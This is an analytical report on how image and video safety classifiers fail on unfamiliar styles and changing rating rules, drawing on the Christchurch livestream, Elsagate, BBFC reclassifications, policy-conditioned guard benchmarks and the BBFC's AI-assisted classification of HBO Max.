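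To test whether style and layout caused the errors, the team changed them while keeping the subject the same. They took 20 sexual and 20 violent images, all realistic and all correctly flagged by classifiers trained on real images. They used Stable Diffusion to redraw each one "in the style of oil painting" at six strengths, from slight to strong. They also rebuilt each image as a grid of two by two, three by three and four by four smaller pictures, for a total of nine variations per original. A person checked the painted versions and removed those whose content had changed, which left 17 originals and 153 variations.

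NudeNet, NSFW_Detector and Q16 generally made more mistakes as the painting effect grew stronger and as the grid grew larger. This is better evidence about style than the comparison between two collections, because every version shows the same body or fight.

The experiment used only 17 original pictures, so a single picture changes the result by six percentage points. By Hoeffding's inequality, the margin of error is about 33 points even if one classifier was tested on all 17. The 153 variations don't help much because they are nine versions of the same few scenes. The classifier had also labelled every original correctly, so accuracy started at 100% and could only fall. Some originals may have been just above the threshold, where almost any edit could have pushed them below it. That is less likely to explain the whole result, because accuracy fell gradually as the applied effect got stronger.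 Still, the experiment is much better evidence that the edits reduce accuracy than of how much they reduce it.

When Qu and colleagues added a small amount of random noise to images that the five specialised classifiers had labelled correctly, each classifier still got at least 99.9% of them right. Slight graininess in a video is therefore unlikely to cause many misses, but a different drawing style might.

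It is debatable whether a painting of a violent act should count as unsafe. Qu and colleagues judged images by what they showed, regardless of style. The BBFC takes a middle position in practice, since stylisation can lower a rating but the violence still counts. If a classifier missed a painted stabbing, the rater would have no chance to make that judgment.

### A good test score and a poor choice of model

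If unfamiliar material causes the errors, training on it should help. Qu and colleagues used 80% of their images to train three new classifiers and held back the other 20% for testing. The first was a small classifier on top of embeddings from CLIP, like the film systems described earlier. The second also used CLIP but learned two text embeddings, one for safe and one for unsafe, and compared each image with both. The third was a version of LLaVA that they trained further and released as PerspectiveVision. They then tested all three, along with GPT-4V, on five image collections from other sources.

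| Classifier | Held-back images | SMID | MultiHeaded collection | NudeNet collection | Self-harm | Violent behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier on CLIP | 0.859 | 0.365 | 0.654 | 0.954 | 0.801 | 0.740 |
| Learned text embeddings on CLIP | 0.687 | 0.623 | 0.500 | 0.984 | 0.971 | 0.931 |
| PerspectiveVision | 0.844 | 0.557 | 0.675 | 0.986 | 0.948 | 0.908 |
| GPT-4V, no further training | 0.717 | 0.532 | 0.577 | 0.991 | 0.924 | 0.921 |

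The small classifier had the best F1 on the held-back images and the worst on four of the five other collections. The classifier with learned text embeddings had the worst score on the held-back images and the best on three of the other collections. Engineers usually choose a model by its score on held-back images, and here they would have picked the one that did worst on most of the new collections.

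The collections differ in their mix of safe and unsafe images, so comparing models within a column is safer than comparing scores across a row. They also follow different labelling standards. People judged SMID's images by their moral content, which isn't the definition the new classifiers had learned. Part of the fall from 0.859 to 0.365 therefore comes from the change in definition, and part may come from differences in how the images look, but the results don't separate the two.

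All four models did well on the NudeNet collection, where the lowest score was 0.954. Explicit nudity in a collection made for training a nudity detector is apparently easy to recognise. PerspectiveVision had the best score on the MultiHeaded collection of 800 generated images, with an F1 of only 0.675. Qu and colleagues attribute its lead to the generated images in its training set, but those came from one gallery and evidently didn't prepare the model for everything that image generators produce.

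### Newer guard models

These results describe models that were available in 2024, and OpenAI has released several generations of models since GPT-4V. GPT-4V, the best model tested, cost about $20 and took 50 minutes for every 1,000 images. Classifying *Forgotten Island* at one frame a second would have cost about $130 and taken five and a half hours. GPT-4V's overall F1 was 0.61 with a prompt asking only whether an image was safe, and 0.68 or 0.71 with prompts that included definitions of the unsafe categories.

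Developers have since built guard models, which are visual language models trained to check content. *SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents one small enough to process an image in roughly 300 milliseconds, or the sampled frames of *Forgotten Island* in about half an hour. It can return a label with or without an explanation. A user can add a new category by defining it in the prompt, without retraining the model. This could make rule changes much easier, although the *PolicyShiftGuard* results from 2026 are a reason to check that a model follows a changed definition.

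SafeVision reached 92.0% accuracy on VisionHarm-T, a large image collection, and 91.3% on the smaller VisionHarm-C. Xu and colleagues report that it beat GPT-4o, the successor to GPT-4V, by 8.6% on the first and 15.5% on the second. SafeVision's accuracy figures are much higher than the F1 scores in the 2024 tests, but the measures and images differ, so the gap doesn't measure how much the field improved between 2024 and 2025.

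VisionHarm-T is also a weak test of unfamiliar content. To build it, the team searched a web collection for harmful images and kept a candidate only if four visual language models all agreed that it belonged to its category. This is a sensible way to get clean labels with little effort, but it removes any harmful image that one of the four failed to recognise. An animated stabbing in a rare style is the kind of image this filter could remove. One of the four models, InternVL2.5-8B, is also one of the two that SafeVision is built on, so the remaining images are ones that a model underlying SafeVision could already recognise.

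VisionHarm-C is more convincing. People labelled all 2,863 of its images, and its fifteen categories include one for adult cartoons, which older collections often lump together with photographs or leave out. The overall accuracy of 91.3% doesn't show the size of any gap in accuracy between real and AI-generated images. About 77% of the images are AI-generated and only 650 are real. If all of the roughly 249 errors were on real images, accuracy on those would be about 62%, and if none were, it would be 100%. The true figure is very likely between these extremes.

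### The Christchurch broadcast

A notorious classifier failure on unfamiliar video occurred on 15 March 2019, when a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, killing 51 people and broadcasting part of the attack live on Facebook. The Classification Office's *Christchurch Mosque Attack Livestream classification decision* (2019) describes the video as 16 minutes and 55 seconds long, filmed in first person by a camera apparently fixed to the attacker's helmet.

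Facebook's automatic systems didn't flag the live video of the New Zealand terrorist attack. In *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, Guy Rosen, then a vice-president at the company, explained that a system needs many thousands of examples to learn a type of content. Facebook had enough examples of nudity, terrorist propaganda and graphic violence in general, he wrote, but very few of this kind of video because such attacks are rare. The systems also had to distinguish it from harmless material that looked similar, such as live-streamed video games. If they flagged thousands of those streams, reviewers might overlook the real attack.

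The viewpoint seems to have been the main difficulty. Fortune's *Facebook Executive Testifies on AI Failure to Detect the Christchurch Mosque Shooting* (2019) reports that Neil Potts, Facebook's public policy director, told British lawmakers a month later that terror footage filmed from the attacker's perspective "was a type of video we had not seen before". Most footage of a shooting shows the gunman. A helmet camera shows little of him except his hands and the weapon, which is also how many shooting games look.

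This account came from the company, which had an interest in blaming the rarity of the event, but a leaked document supports it. Gizmodo's *How the 2019 Christchurch Massacre Changed Facebook Forever* describes a 22-page internal review, dated 27 June 2019, that the former employee Frances Haugen disclosed. According to the review, the classifier for graphic violence gave the broadcast a relatively low score. The reviewers also found that Facebook's systems could detect violations only after five minutes of a broadcast, so unfamiliar footage wasn't the only weakness.

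Facebook then collected the examples it had lacked: footage from police body cameras, videos from the military, and recordings of recreational shooting and simulations. The Week's *How police footage will help Facebook target mass shooter live streams* reports that the company planned to give London's Metropolitan Police body cameras for firearms training and use the recordings. According to the internal review, the new detector and improvements to another tool could together flag a live-streamed shooting in about 12 seconds.

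Facebook's detection time fell from five minutes to 12 seconds after engineers added first-person footage, which is good evidence that the missing examples mattered. But Facebook also made other changes, and the 12-second figure is the company's own. Later events suggest that the improvement was incomplete. Gizmodo lists two later shootings that were broadcast on Facebook without its systems flagging them. The Next Web (2021), citing a *Wall Street Journal* report, wrote that Facebook's AI still couldn't consistently identify first-person shooting videos.

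Vice ran clips of the attack through Rekognition, Amazon's image-recognition service, and found that software could detect weapons in such footage. But flagging every gun on Facebook would also have flagged videos of shooting ranges, hunting trips and sporting events, which the site permits. Rosen wrote that Facebook carried millions of live broadcasts every day. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 1,000 false alarms for every million harmless broadcasts. The precision problem described in earlier sections is most extreme here, because on almost every day no broadcast would show a mass shooting and every alarm would be false.

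People didn't catch the video in time after the classifier missed it. Fewer than 200 people watched the live broadcast, and none of them reported it. The first report arrived 29 minutes after the video began, 12 minutes after it had ended. Facebook urgently reviewed reports about recently ended broadcasts only when the user gave suicide as the reason. This user had chosen another reason, so the report went through a slower procedure. About 4,000 people had viewed the original by the time Facebook removed it.

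Finding the copies was a different problem. Facebook used matching, which compares a new upload with a video already on file. Matching can't discover a new attack, but it should be good at finding repeats of a known one. In the first 24 hours, it blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload, or about 80%, and Facebook had to remove about 300,000 others that got through.

Rosen attributed many of the misses to people who were not trying to evade detection. Some had filmed a television or computer screen with a phone, and websites had cut and re-recorded the video in other formats. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions. The accidental changes are natural shifts, like a change of camera or drawing style. Uploaders who deliberately alter a video to avoid detection are a separate problem because they can adapt to whatever the system learns.

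Facebook caught some of the altered copies by matching their soundtracks, which hadn't changed with the picture. Audio could also help a film-rating system. If a classifier wasn't trained on a particular style of animation, screams or threats on the soundtrack may still resemble those in its training data. This wouldn't help with a silent scene, or with a comic one where the screaming is part of the joke.

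Film services can collect examples of first-person violence more easily than Facebook can, because it is rare in news footage but fairly common in horror and action films. They can do this before they have to rate the next such film. The examples may need to show violence from that specific viewpoint. Facebook had plenty of graphic violence in its training data, but that wasn't enough for its classifier to recognize the Christchurch video, which was filmed from the shooter's point of view.

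### Disturbing cartoons with children's characters

Some YouTube videos place popular children's characters in disturbing scenes, a phenomenon known as Elsagate, after the heroine of Disney's *Frozen*. The videos look like ordinary cartoons for small children, and a child can easily come across one while looking for a genuine cartoon.

Detectors for live-action violence and pornography are a poor starting point for finding such material in animated videos, partly because drawings lack the photographic texture that image models tend to rely on.

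Labels such as blood and nudity don't fit these videos either. A video in which a favourite character is tied up, terrified or humiliated may contain neither, so a detector could correctly report that both are absent and still not help a parent. A classifier could even learn to treat bright colours and well-known characters as signs that a video is harmless, because they are so common in ordinary cartoons.

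The researchers who first studied the problem had to build their own training data. *Characterizing Abhorrent, Misinformative, and Mistargeted Content on YouTube* (2021) explains that no collection of Elsagate videos existed, nor any collection of suitable and unsuitable videos aimed at toddlers. The researchers searched YouTube using keywords from videos posted on Reddit, then labelled the results. They trained a deep-learning classifier that also used each video's metadata, the information that accompanies it on the site.

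The first version sorted videos into several categories and performed badly. The researchers then merged the categories into two, appropriate and inappropriate, and reached what they call "rather acceptable accuracy".

Merging labels can raise accuracy even if the model doesn't improve. Suppose a classifier with three labels, "suitable", "disturbing" and "adults only", receives 100 disturbing videos. It labels 60 of them disturbing, 25 adults only and 15 suitable, so it is right 60% of the time. If "disturbing" and "adults only" become a single label, "inappropriate", the same answers are right 85% of the time. Merging works well for a service that only wants to remove unsuitable videos from a children's app, because mistaking disturbing videos for adults-only ones does no harm there. It loses too much information for age ratings, because the merged label no longer records severity.

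The researchers found the videos using keywords from Reddit, which lead to the kinds of video that adults had already noticed and complained about. This also limits what the accuracy figure can predict. If new videos use other characters, titles or drawing styles, a classifier trained on the earlier ones may miss them, and a test on videos found with the same keywords wouldn't reveal the errors.

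## When the same scene needs a different rating

An age rating can be wrong even when a classifier recognises everything in the film. In the 1961 musical *West Side Story*, gang members stab and shoot each other. According to Fandom Pulse's *Classic 'West Side Story' Film Reclassified*, the BBFC rated the film PG for home release in 1986, kept it at PG in 1994, 2003 and 2005, and later raised it to 12, although the stabbings had always been in the film. A classifier that had learned the 2005 standard would now give the film too low a rating, even if it detected every stabbing and shooting.

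The same scene can need a different rating because an age rating depends on both the relevant facts about a film and the rule applied to them. Rules differ between countries and over time. When a rule changes, a film's rating may change even though the film has not.

### Old films under new guidelines

The BBFC applies its current guidelines when a distributor resubmits an older film, as its president, Natasha Kaplinsky, noted in the BBFC's *110 years of classifying content*. The ratings of several well-known titles have gone up as a result:

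| Title | Earlier rating | Later rating | Issues behind the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Star Wars: Episode I – The Phantom Menace* | U | PG | Moderate violence, scary scenes |
| *Frasier* | PG | 12 | Language, drug references |
| *West Side Story* | PG | 12 | Discrimination, violence, sexual threat |
| *High School DxD BorN* | 15 | 18 | Sexual threat and sexual violence |

The A.V. Club's *Fear leads to anger, anger leads to hate* reports the *Star Wars* and *Frasier* changes, and also that *Fight Club* and *The Crow* went down from 18 to 15. The change to *High School DxD BorN*, a Japanese animated series, forced a recall in 2021. According to Anime News Network (2025), the BBFC explained that attitudes towards sexual threat and sexual violence had "moved on".

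Ratings move in both directions, so raising every rating by one category would not correct an old catalogue. Kermode (2024), in *New BBFC guidelines published*, describes how the BBFC gradually relaxed its standards over three decades, then took a tougher line in 2024 on sexual violence, suicide and self-harm. The BBFC says the 2024 edition also changed how it treats sex scenes at the border between 12 and 15, violence across the categories and some depictions of drug misuse.

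These examples don't show what share of old ratings is out of date, because the BBFC reconsiders only films that are resubmitted. Other films keep their ratings, even if the current rule might not support them. Follows's *How much sexual violence is there in mainstream movies?* discusses *The Duchess*, which was rated 12A. Press reports said it could become a 15 under an earlier revision if the distributor resubmitted it.

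Changes in rating guidelines are a problem for anyone training a classifier on past ratings. Twenty-five years of UK ratings would mix labels from five or six editions of the guidelines, and the classifier would learn a compromise between them. Giving it the year of each rating would help it learn how standards changed, but not what the next edition will require.

Viewers don't always welcome a new rating. The BBFC raised *Mary Poppins* from U to PG in February 2024, and Screen Daily reports that 56 of the 224 complaints about BBFC classifications that year concerned the film. A system that applied the new rule perfectly would have provoked the same complaints.

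### The same film in two countries

Countries' rating categories differ in their age limits and in whether a parent's presence can override them. In the United States, a viewer under 17 needs a parent or guardian to see an R film, and nobody aged 17 or under is admitted to an NC-17 film. A fourteen-year-old can therefore see an R film with a parent, but cannot see a film rated 15 in a British cinema, even with a parent.

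A conversion table can't reliably translate one country's ratings into another's. *The Suicide Squad* and *Once Upon a Time… in Hollywood* both got an R in the United States, but the BBFC gave the first a 15 and the second an 18. A service that converted every R to the same BBFC rating would mislabel at least one of them. A classifier trained on US ratings has the same problem, because both films have the same label in its training data.

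Applying one medium's rating to another raises a similar objection. In October 2025, Meta announced that it would use the PG-13 film rating to guide what teenagers see on Instagram. The Motion Picture Association, the industry body behind the US ratings, demanded that Meta stop using the term. It argued that a PG-13 rating comes from parents who have watched the whole film, whereas Meta relies heavily on software to sort posts. The objection has some merit whatever the legal position, because a post and a film can show the same punch, but only the film has a plot that might justify it.

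### Predicting US ratings from scripts, trailers and clips

Several research teams have trained models to predict a US rating directly, without a written rule. The models' scores look respectable, but each test set came from the same collection as the training examples.

| System | Inputs | Data | Test set | Headline score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts (2019) | Dialogue, emotion words, genre | 7,040 films | Random 10%, with the same mix of ratings | 78% weighted F1 |
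| Trailers (2021) | Video, sound, speech as text | 1,443 trailers | Each fifth of the collection in turn | 86% weighted F1 |
| Clips (2025) | 20 small frames per clip, no sound | 323 clips | 25% of the collection | 88% accuracy |

In *Rating for Parents* (2019), Shafaei, Safi Samghabadi and colleagues tried to predict a film's rating from its script, while producers could still change the film cheaply. A program that only counted bad words reached a weighted F1 of 64%. Their neural network reached 78% using the dialogue in order, the film's genre, and the share of words expressing emotions such as fear or disgust.

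Weighted F1 averages the F1 for each rating in proportion to the number of films with that rating. Their test results, with the true rating in each row, show what this can hide:

| True rating | Predicted G | Predicted PG | Predicted PG-13 | Predicted R | Predicted NC-17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| PG | 0 | 75 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| PG-13 | 0 | 29 | 136 | 20 | 0 |
| R | 0 | 16 | 49 | 336 | 0 |
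| NC-17 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The model rated 547 of 702 films correctly, or 78%, while a program that always answered R would have got 57%. It never predicted a G or an NC-17. When all five ratings count equally, its average F1 is only about 44%. The model under-rated 96 films, which is the more dangerous error, and over-rated 59. It rated sixteen R films as PG, two categories too low.

F1 was 84% for crime films but only 73% for animation and 70% for family films, the genres where parents might rely on a rating most. Even the 73% was measured on animation similar to what the classifier had trained on, because a random split puts most of the collection's 283 animated films in the training set.

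The trailer system had the advantage of pictures and sound. In *A Case Study of Deep Learning Based Multi-Modal Methods*, Shafaei, Smailis and colleagues (2021) sorted trailers into green-band ones, which they treated as suitable for children, and red-band ones for restricted or mature audiences. These ratings depend on circumstances. A green-band trailer only has to suit the audience of the film that follows it, so one shown before an NC-17 film may not suit children. The team therefore counted a trailer marked for "appropriate" audiences as green only if it advertised a G or PG film. This made the labels cleaner but excluded many borderline trailers, which probably made the test easier.

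Combining all three inputs raised the weighted F1 to 86%, from 83% for speech alone. But recall on red-band trailers was only 65%, so the system labelled about 140 of the 403 as suitable for children. A service that saw only the weighted F1 might not expect this.

The team watched 40 misclassified trailers to find out why. Some violent shots were so brief that they probably fell between the sampled frames. The speech recogniser sometimes mistranscribed "please" as a sexual term. The words "gun" and "shot" led the text model to flag harmless trailers, so it seems to have used those words as a shortcut. In some musicals, smooth jazz accompanied the violence, so the soundtrack gave little sign of it. Most of these errors came from failing to detect what was in the trailer, and a better rating rule wouldn't fix them.

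The model trained on clips has the highest headline score, 88%, but the weakest evidence. *Video-Based MPAA Rating Prediction* used about 80 clips for each of four ratings, so its test set had only about 80 clips in total. By Hoeffding's inequality, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points. The score is also the best from 27 combinations of model and training method, so with such a small test set it is probably partly luck.

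*Video-Based MPAA Rating Prediction* describes the test clips as unseen, but an unseen clip can still come from a film that supplied training clips. If that happened, the model could have recognised a film's colours or sets and repeated its rating. Putting all of a film's clips in either the training set or the test set would rule this out.

None of the three tests shows how well a model would do on a new genre, period or country. Researchers could test performance on a new period by training a model on films released before 2015 and testing it on later ones. A test on another country would need that country's ratings, and a model that can output only G, PG, PG-13 or R cannot assign a British 12A.

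### Testing whether a model follows the rule

In July 2026, *PolicyShiftGuard* introduced PolicyShiftBench, a test that pairs the same image with different policies. It contains 2,000 cases built from 265 images and 28 written policies. The policies cover seven kinds of risk, such as nudity and violence, in settings that range from strict family protection to medical education. For example, a medical policy may permit nudity in a textbook photograph that a family policy blocks. Of the 265 images, 262 are acceptable under at least one policy and unacceptable under another.

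Accuracy and F1 scores can hide a model's failure to apply the policy. If half the cases are unacceptable, a program that blocks everything has 50% accuracy and an F1 of 67%. One small version of Qwen, a family of open models, had similar scores on half of the benchmark, with 50.0% accuracy and an F1 of 65.9%.

The Policy Shift Score avoids this problem. It groups the cases that share an image and a kind of risk, then forms every pair in which one policy permits the image and the other blocks it. A pair counts as correct only if the model gets both answers right, and the score is the average share of correct pairs across groups. Suppose an image appears under two permissive policies and three strict ones, making six pairs. A model that blocks it every time is right in three of the five cases but gets no pairs right. A model whose only mistake is under a strict policy gets four of the six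 pairs right.

| Model | Accuracy, training policies | Accuracy, held-out policies | Average Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 52.0% | 50.7% | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6% | 68.9% | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.1% | 78.3% | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.3% | 69.9% | 72.1 |
| People | 88.0% | 90.0% | Not reported |

"Training policies" here means the families of policies used to train PolicyShiftGuard-7B, the team's model. If only the decision to block or permit counted, tossing a coin for each case would give a Policy Shift Score of about 25. Llama Guard 4, a content-moderation model, scored 1.6 because it nearly always gave the same answer whatever the policy.

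PolicyShiftGuard-7B did much better because its training included pairs of policies with opposite answers for the same image. Training adds the penalty max(0, m − (s⁺ − s⁻)), where s⁺ is the model's "unsafe" score under the blocking policy, s⁻ is its "unsafe" score under the permissive one, and m is the gap the engineers want between them. If m is 1 and the scores are 2.0 and 1.7, the penalty is 0.7, and it disappears once the gap reaches 1. The model can't reduce this penalty by recognising the image alone, because the image is the same in both cases. Without the penalty, average F1 fell from 76.9% to 59.2%.

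The held-out policies are the better guide to age ratings, since a new edition of the BBFC's guidelines would also be a policy the model wasn't trained on. The specialised model's accuracy fell by 16.4 percentage points on them. People and Gemini 3 Flash were more accurate on these cases than on the others, so the cases weren't simply harder. Gemini was also more accurate than the specialised model on them (78.3% against 69.9%), although the specialised model still scored higher on pairs (70.4 against 55.9). Anyone choosing between the two for a new rulebook should test both on it rather than rely on the averages.

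The benchmark is a much better test of rule-following than of perception. Three vision-language models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it showed a real weapon, and a majority vote settled disagreements. Fixed rules then turned the facts into labels. The models agreed on 97.5% of the facts, but they could all overlook the same wound in an unfamiliar drawing style. The images are also static and the policies short and structured, whereas a film rater has to follow a story and apply much looser guidelines.

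An earlier benchmark, SafeEditBench, makes it hard both to recognise what an image shows and to apply the right rule. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) used an image editor to make safe copies of harmful pictures, for instance by turning a weapon into a camera. People then labelled 62 pairs under five policies. The most permissive policy allows everything, while the strictest forbids even a kiss and makes 59% of the images unsafe. A classifier that learned the strictest policy perfectly and kept applying it would be only 41% accurate under the most permissive one. PolicyShiftGuard-7B's average F1 across safe and unsafe images was 61.7 on this benchmark, compared with 48.7 for the model it was built on. This is a real improvement, but the model is still far from good enough to rate films unsupervised.

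### Recording facts first

PolicyShiftBench's labeling method also suggests a remedy for rating systems. As in the IARC games tool, a person or a model would record the facts about the content without judging them, and a fixed rule for each territory would turn those facts into a rating.

Suppose the record for a scene lists a visible knife wound, no blood and a stylised, dance-like fight. Suppose also that one country's rule allows this at PG because of the stylisation, while another's requires a 12 for any visible stabbing. If the second country relaxes its rule, staff can edit one line and recalculate the ratings for the whole catalogue without watching the films again or retraining a model.

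This works only if the record contains the facts that the new rule needs. The BBFC's 2005 advice on *West Side Story*, as Fandom Pulse quotes it, describes violence that is mostly stylised dance, and a gang holding a woman in a threatening way before she is rescued. The new advice lists a clear view of the knife's impact, men lifting the woman's skirt and lowering another man onto her, and sexist and transphobic remarks. Scene Magazine's *West Side Story reclassified over ‘sexist and transphobic’ language* gives an example, in which someone tells the character Anybodys to "go wear a skirt". The quoted 2005 advice on discrimination covers only ethnic insults, so a database made from it would have no entry for that remark, and a new rule about such remarks would miss it.

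A record therefore needs more detail than any current rule uses, and even a detailed record may not capture tone. For example, it is easy to record that a policeman in *Wonka* pushes a man's head under water. But the film stayed at PG because the policeman is comically inept, and recording that takes some judgment.

### CLEARD, written policies and past cases

In a pilot launched in May 2025, an expert watches a title once, and CLEARD, a tool from the BBFC's technology company, uses the resulting metadata to generate ratings for several countries (BBFC, 2025). CLEARD covers only streaming and video on demand, and where a country requires formal approval, it offers local ratings only once it has that approval. With the BBFC's tool for HBO Max, by contrast, AI produces the metadata and people decide the rating.

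CLEARD should be much less vulnerable to an unfamiliar drawing style because it relies on a human expert, and a person can usually recognise a stabbing in any style. But if the expert overlooks a scene, every country's rating is based on the same incomplete record. Separate national viewings would give the other countries a chance to notice the scene.

CLEARD can also apply a country's standard wrongly. The BBFC says it combines compliance data with AI and machine-learning algorithms, so its rating step may be partly learned. If so, staff might not be able to correct it by editing a line. The launch announcement calls the ratings accurate but gives no error rate. The most useful figure would be the share of titles in each country that CLEARD rates lower than the country's own raters do.

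CLEARD is under some outside scrutiny, at least in Germany. In June 2025, the BBFC (2025) announced that the FSK, the German film industry's rating body, was seeking accreditation for CLEARD from the federal authorities. Accreditation would give CLEARD's German ratings legal backing, but it wouldn't show how accurate CLEARD is elsewhere.

A policy-conditioned model, such as PolicyShiftGuard-7B, takes a picture and a written rule together and returns a decision, so staff can update it just by editing the rule. But it can miss a knife in the picture or misread the rule, and the wrong answer looks the same in both cases. Asking the model to list the facts before it applies the rule would help reviewers tell which error occurred, provided the decision actually follows from the list.

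A case library replaces the written rule with past decisions. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one for posts on Xiaohongshu, the social network known in English as RedNote. A model turns each post into a structured summary that keeps the most suspicious passages word for word. The system converts the summary into an embedding and finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000. Each of these cases counts as one vote for its label if it is similar enough to the post to meet the threshold set for that case, and the post gets the label with the most votes.

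Staff can change the rating policy by relabelling old cases. Suppose nine film scenes are similar enough to a new scene to count towards its rating, which is decided by majority. Five are labelled PG and four are labelled 12, so the new scene gets a PG. If the board reclassifies one of the five as a 12, the new scene gets a 12, with no change to the model or the embeddings. The BBFC's reclassified films could supply such relabelled cases.

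Lu and colleagues tested the method on 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women, including 10,000 whose labels had changed after a policy revision. In the best categories, precision reached 86.8% and recall 90.1% under the old and new policies together. These results are encouraging for policy updates, but they are weak evidence about films because they come from one narrow subject on one network.

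The method handles some unfamiliar content sensibly by sending a post to a person if no past case is similar enough to vote. This safeguard depends on how the embedding measures similarity. If it places an animated stabbing closest to the many harmless cartoon fights in the library, those cases will vote and the scene will pass. Relabelling has a similar weakness, because staff have to find every old case that the new policy affects, and any they miss will still vote with its old label.

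## Human review of flagged scenes in the BBFC's classification of HBO Max

When HBO Max opened in the UK on 26 March 2026, every title in its catalogue carried a BBFC age rating. The BBFC said the following month that it had used an AI tool to help rate them in time. *BBFC deploys AI tool to classify HBO Max library* (Roseveare, 2026) reports that the tool generated metadata highlighting issues such as violence, nudity or language, which the BBFC's compliance officers reviewed. The officers decided every rating and were responsible for the content advice.

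The tool probably didn't scan the whole catalogue, because the agreement announced in February allowed the BBFC to supply existing ratings as well as produce new ones. Films such as *Dune: Part One* already had BBFC ratings from their cinema releases.

### Six months and 1,570 working days

The BBFC finished the job in six months, and it estimates that the same volume would previously have taken 1,570 officer working days. These figures are hard to compare because the first is elapsed time and the second is labour. Six months contain about 130 working days, so twelve officers watching everything without the tool would also have finished in about six months. The BBFC hasn't published how many officer days the job took with the tool, so outsiders can't calculate the saving.

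In 2023, the BBFC suggested that an early prototype could cut the time needed by 60%. With that saving, classifying HBO Max would have taken 628 officer days, or about five officers for six months. But saving that much time is hard without watching less. If an officer spends 80% of the day watching and 20% writing up tags and advice, a tool that did all the writing would save only 20%. To save 60%, the officer would also have to halve the viewing time, by skipping scenes or playing them faster.

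It is unclear whether officers did either of these things. In its public statements, the BBFC describes the tool as highlighting issues "for human review" but doesn't say how much of the remaining material anyone watched. The government hasn't clarified this either. In *British Board of Film Classification*, a written answer to a parliamentary question, Twycross (2026) expects officers to remain "fully involved in the classification process" and mentions safeguards such as audits and spot checks. An officer who watches every minute is fully involved, but the phrase could also describe one who watches only the flagged scenes and then decides the rating.

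### The prototype built with Amazon

The BBFC began developing a tagging tool in a project that ran from July 2022 to December 2023, with funding from the government agency Innovate UK. The University of Bath, a project partner, attributes the project to cost, saying that having a person view everything in full in each territory was "not viable financially or logistically". Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, supplied the technology. BBFC minutes (2023) record that its Board of Classification heard from AWS in February 2023 and supported moving to the next stage.

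That June, the BBFC announced that the tool had achieved 80% accuracy at identifying content issues in alpha testing, an early stage of trials. The BBFC didn't describe the test set or say what share of issues the tool missed. If the test used 1,000 clips, of which 100 contained an issue, 80% accuracy would mean 200 errors. These could be 200 false alarms and no misses, or 100 false alarms and 100 misses, in which case the tool found none of the issues.

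A talk at an AWS conference in late 2023 gave much more detail. In *Harnessing 110 years of insights* (Edebol, Mann and Ting, 2023), Marta Edebol of the BBFC and two AWS colleagues explained that they had trained the prototype on more than 1,600 films, some of them only excerpts, using the time-stamped tags that officers had recorded while watching. The prototype worked in these steps:

1. It cut the film into clips of about 30 seconds, which BBFC experts considered long enough to capture a scene.
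2. It sampled frames from each clip and passed them through a pretrained image network.
3. It turned the soundtrack into a spectrogram, a picture of the sound's frequencies over time, and extracted features from that as it would from any other image.
4. It transcribed the speech.
5. A single model combined all three inputs and predicted the strength of six issues: violence, threat and horror, injury detail, sex and nudity, discrimination, and sexual violence.
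6. A separate filter compared the transcript with the BBFC's list of profanities, after reducing each word to its root so that it would catch every form.

The prototype didn't output an age rating. It was good at recognising clips with no issue and clips with extreme violence, but had difficulty distinguishing moderate violence from strong violence, which is the difference between a 12 and a 15 in the BBFC's guidelines.

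Pauline Ting, the AWS data scientist who presented the model, attributed the difficulty to missing context. Violence against a protagonist in their own home would get a higher rating than the same violence in someone else's home, and a 30-second clip may not show whose home it is. A compliance officer who has watched the film from the beginning knows whose home it is, but one who opens only the flagged clip may not, so reviewing isolated scenes would remove some of the context that human review is meant to add.

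The prototype handled only films in English and didn't really support animation. Ting explained that cartoon violence deserves a lower rating than the same violence against a live actor, citing *SpongeBob SquarePants*. That is a concern about over-rating cartoons, but under-rating them is the greater danger for children, and animation unsuitable for them isn't rare. Anime made up 40% of what distributors submitted to the BBFC for DVD and Blu-ray in 2025, and a third of the anime it classified that year was rated 15 or 18. HBO Max also carries adult animation.

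The tool changed after 2023, so some of the prototype's weaknesses may be gone. Broadcast, a trade magazine, reports that before using the HBO Max tool, the BBFC tested it on nine content issues, three more than the prototype covered. Film Stories' *BBFC clarifies potential use of generative AI in streaming classification* reports plans to use generative AI in the classification process. But the BBFC hasn't published the results of its tests on the nine issues, or said whether the new tool can handle animation and films in other languages.

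### Why a reviewer sees false alarms but not misses

The 2023 talk showed a false alarm on a clip from the science-fiction horror film *Significant Other*, in which somebody pokes a stick into some goo. Officers had recorded no violence in the clip, but the prototype predicted "very strong violence". Cai Mann of AWS suggested that it had confused the poking with a stabbing, and perhaps a bird's scream with a human one.

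Mistaking a stick going into goo for a stabbing does little harm if an officer reviews the clip. The officer watches for half a minute, sees the goo and rejects the tag. But if the animation makes a real stabbing look like a stick going into goo, and the tool gives it a low score, the scene isn't flagged, so an officer who reviews only flagged scenes never sees it.

The BBFC's own records have the same asymmetry. When an officer confirms or rejects a flag, the BBFC learns more about the tool's precision but nothing about its recall. A team that judged the tool by these records could easily make it worse. For example, raising the threshold would leave officers fewer false alarms to reject, but the records wouldn't show the extra misses.

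Corrections may not improve the tool either. The BBFC doesn't use the content it classifies to train or retrain the AI, which protects the studio's intellectual property. An officer can correct one title's record by rejecting the stabbing tag, but the tool can make the same mistake in the next title.

A short formula shows how much a reviewer can recover. Let r be the tool's recall and a the share of correctly flagged scenes that the officer confirms. Let w be the share of unflagged material that the officer watches, and b the share of sensitive scenes that the officer notices there. If the sensitive scenes are spread evenly through the unflagged material, the recall of the tool and the officer together is:

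R = ra + (1 − r)wb

An officer who watches only flagged scenes can't find anything the tool missed, so w is zero and R is ra. Even if the officer is perfect, R can't be higher than r.

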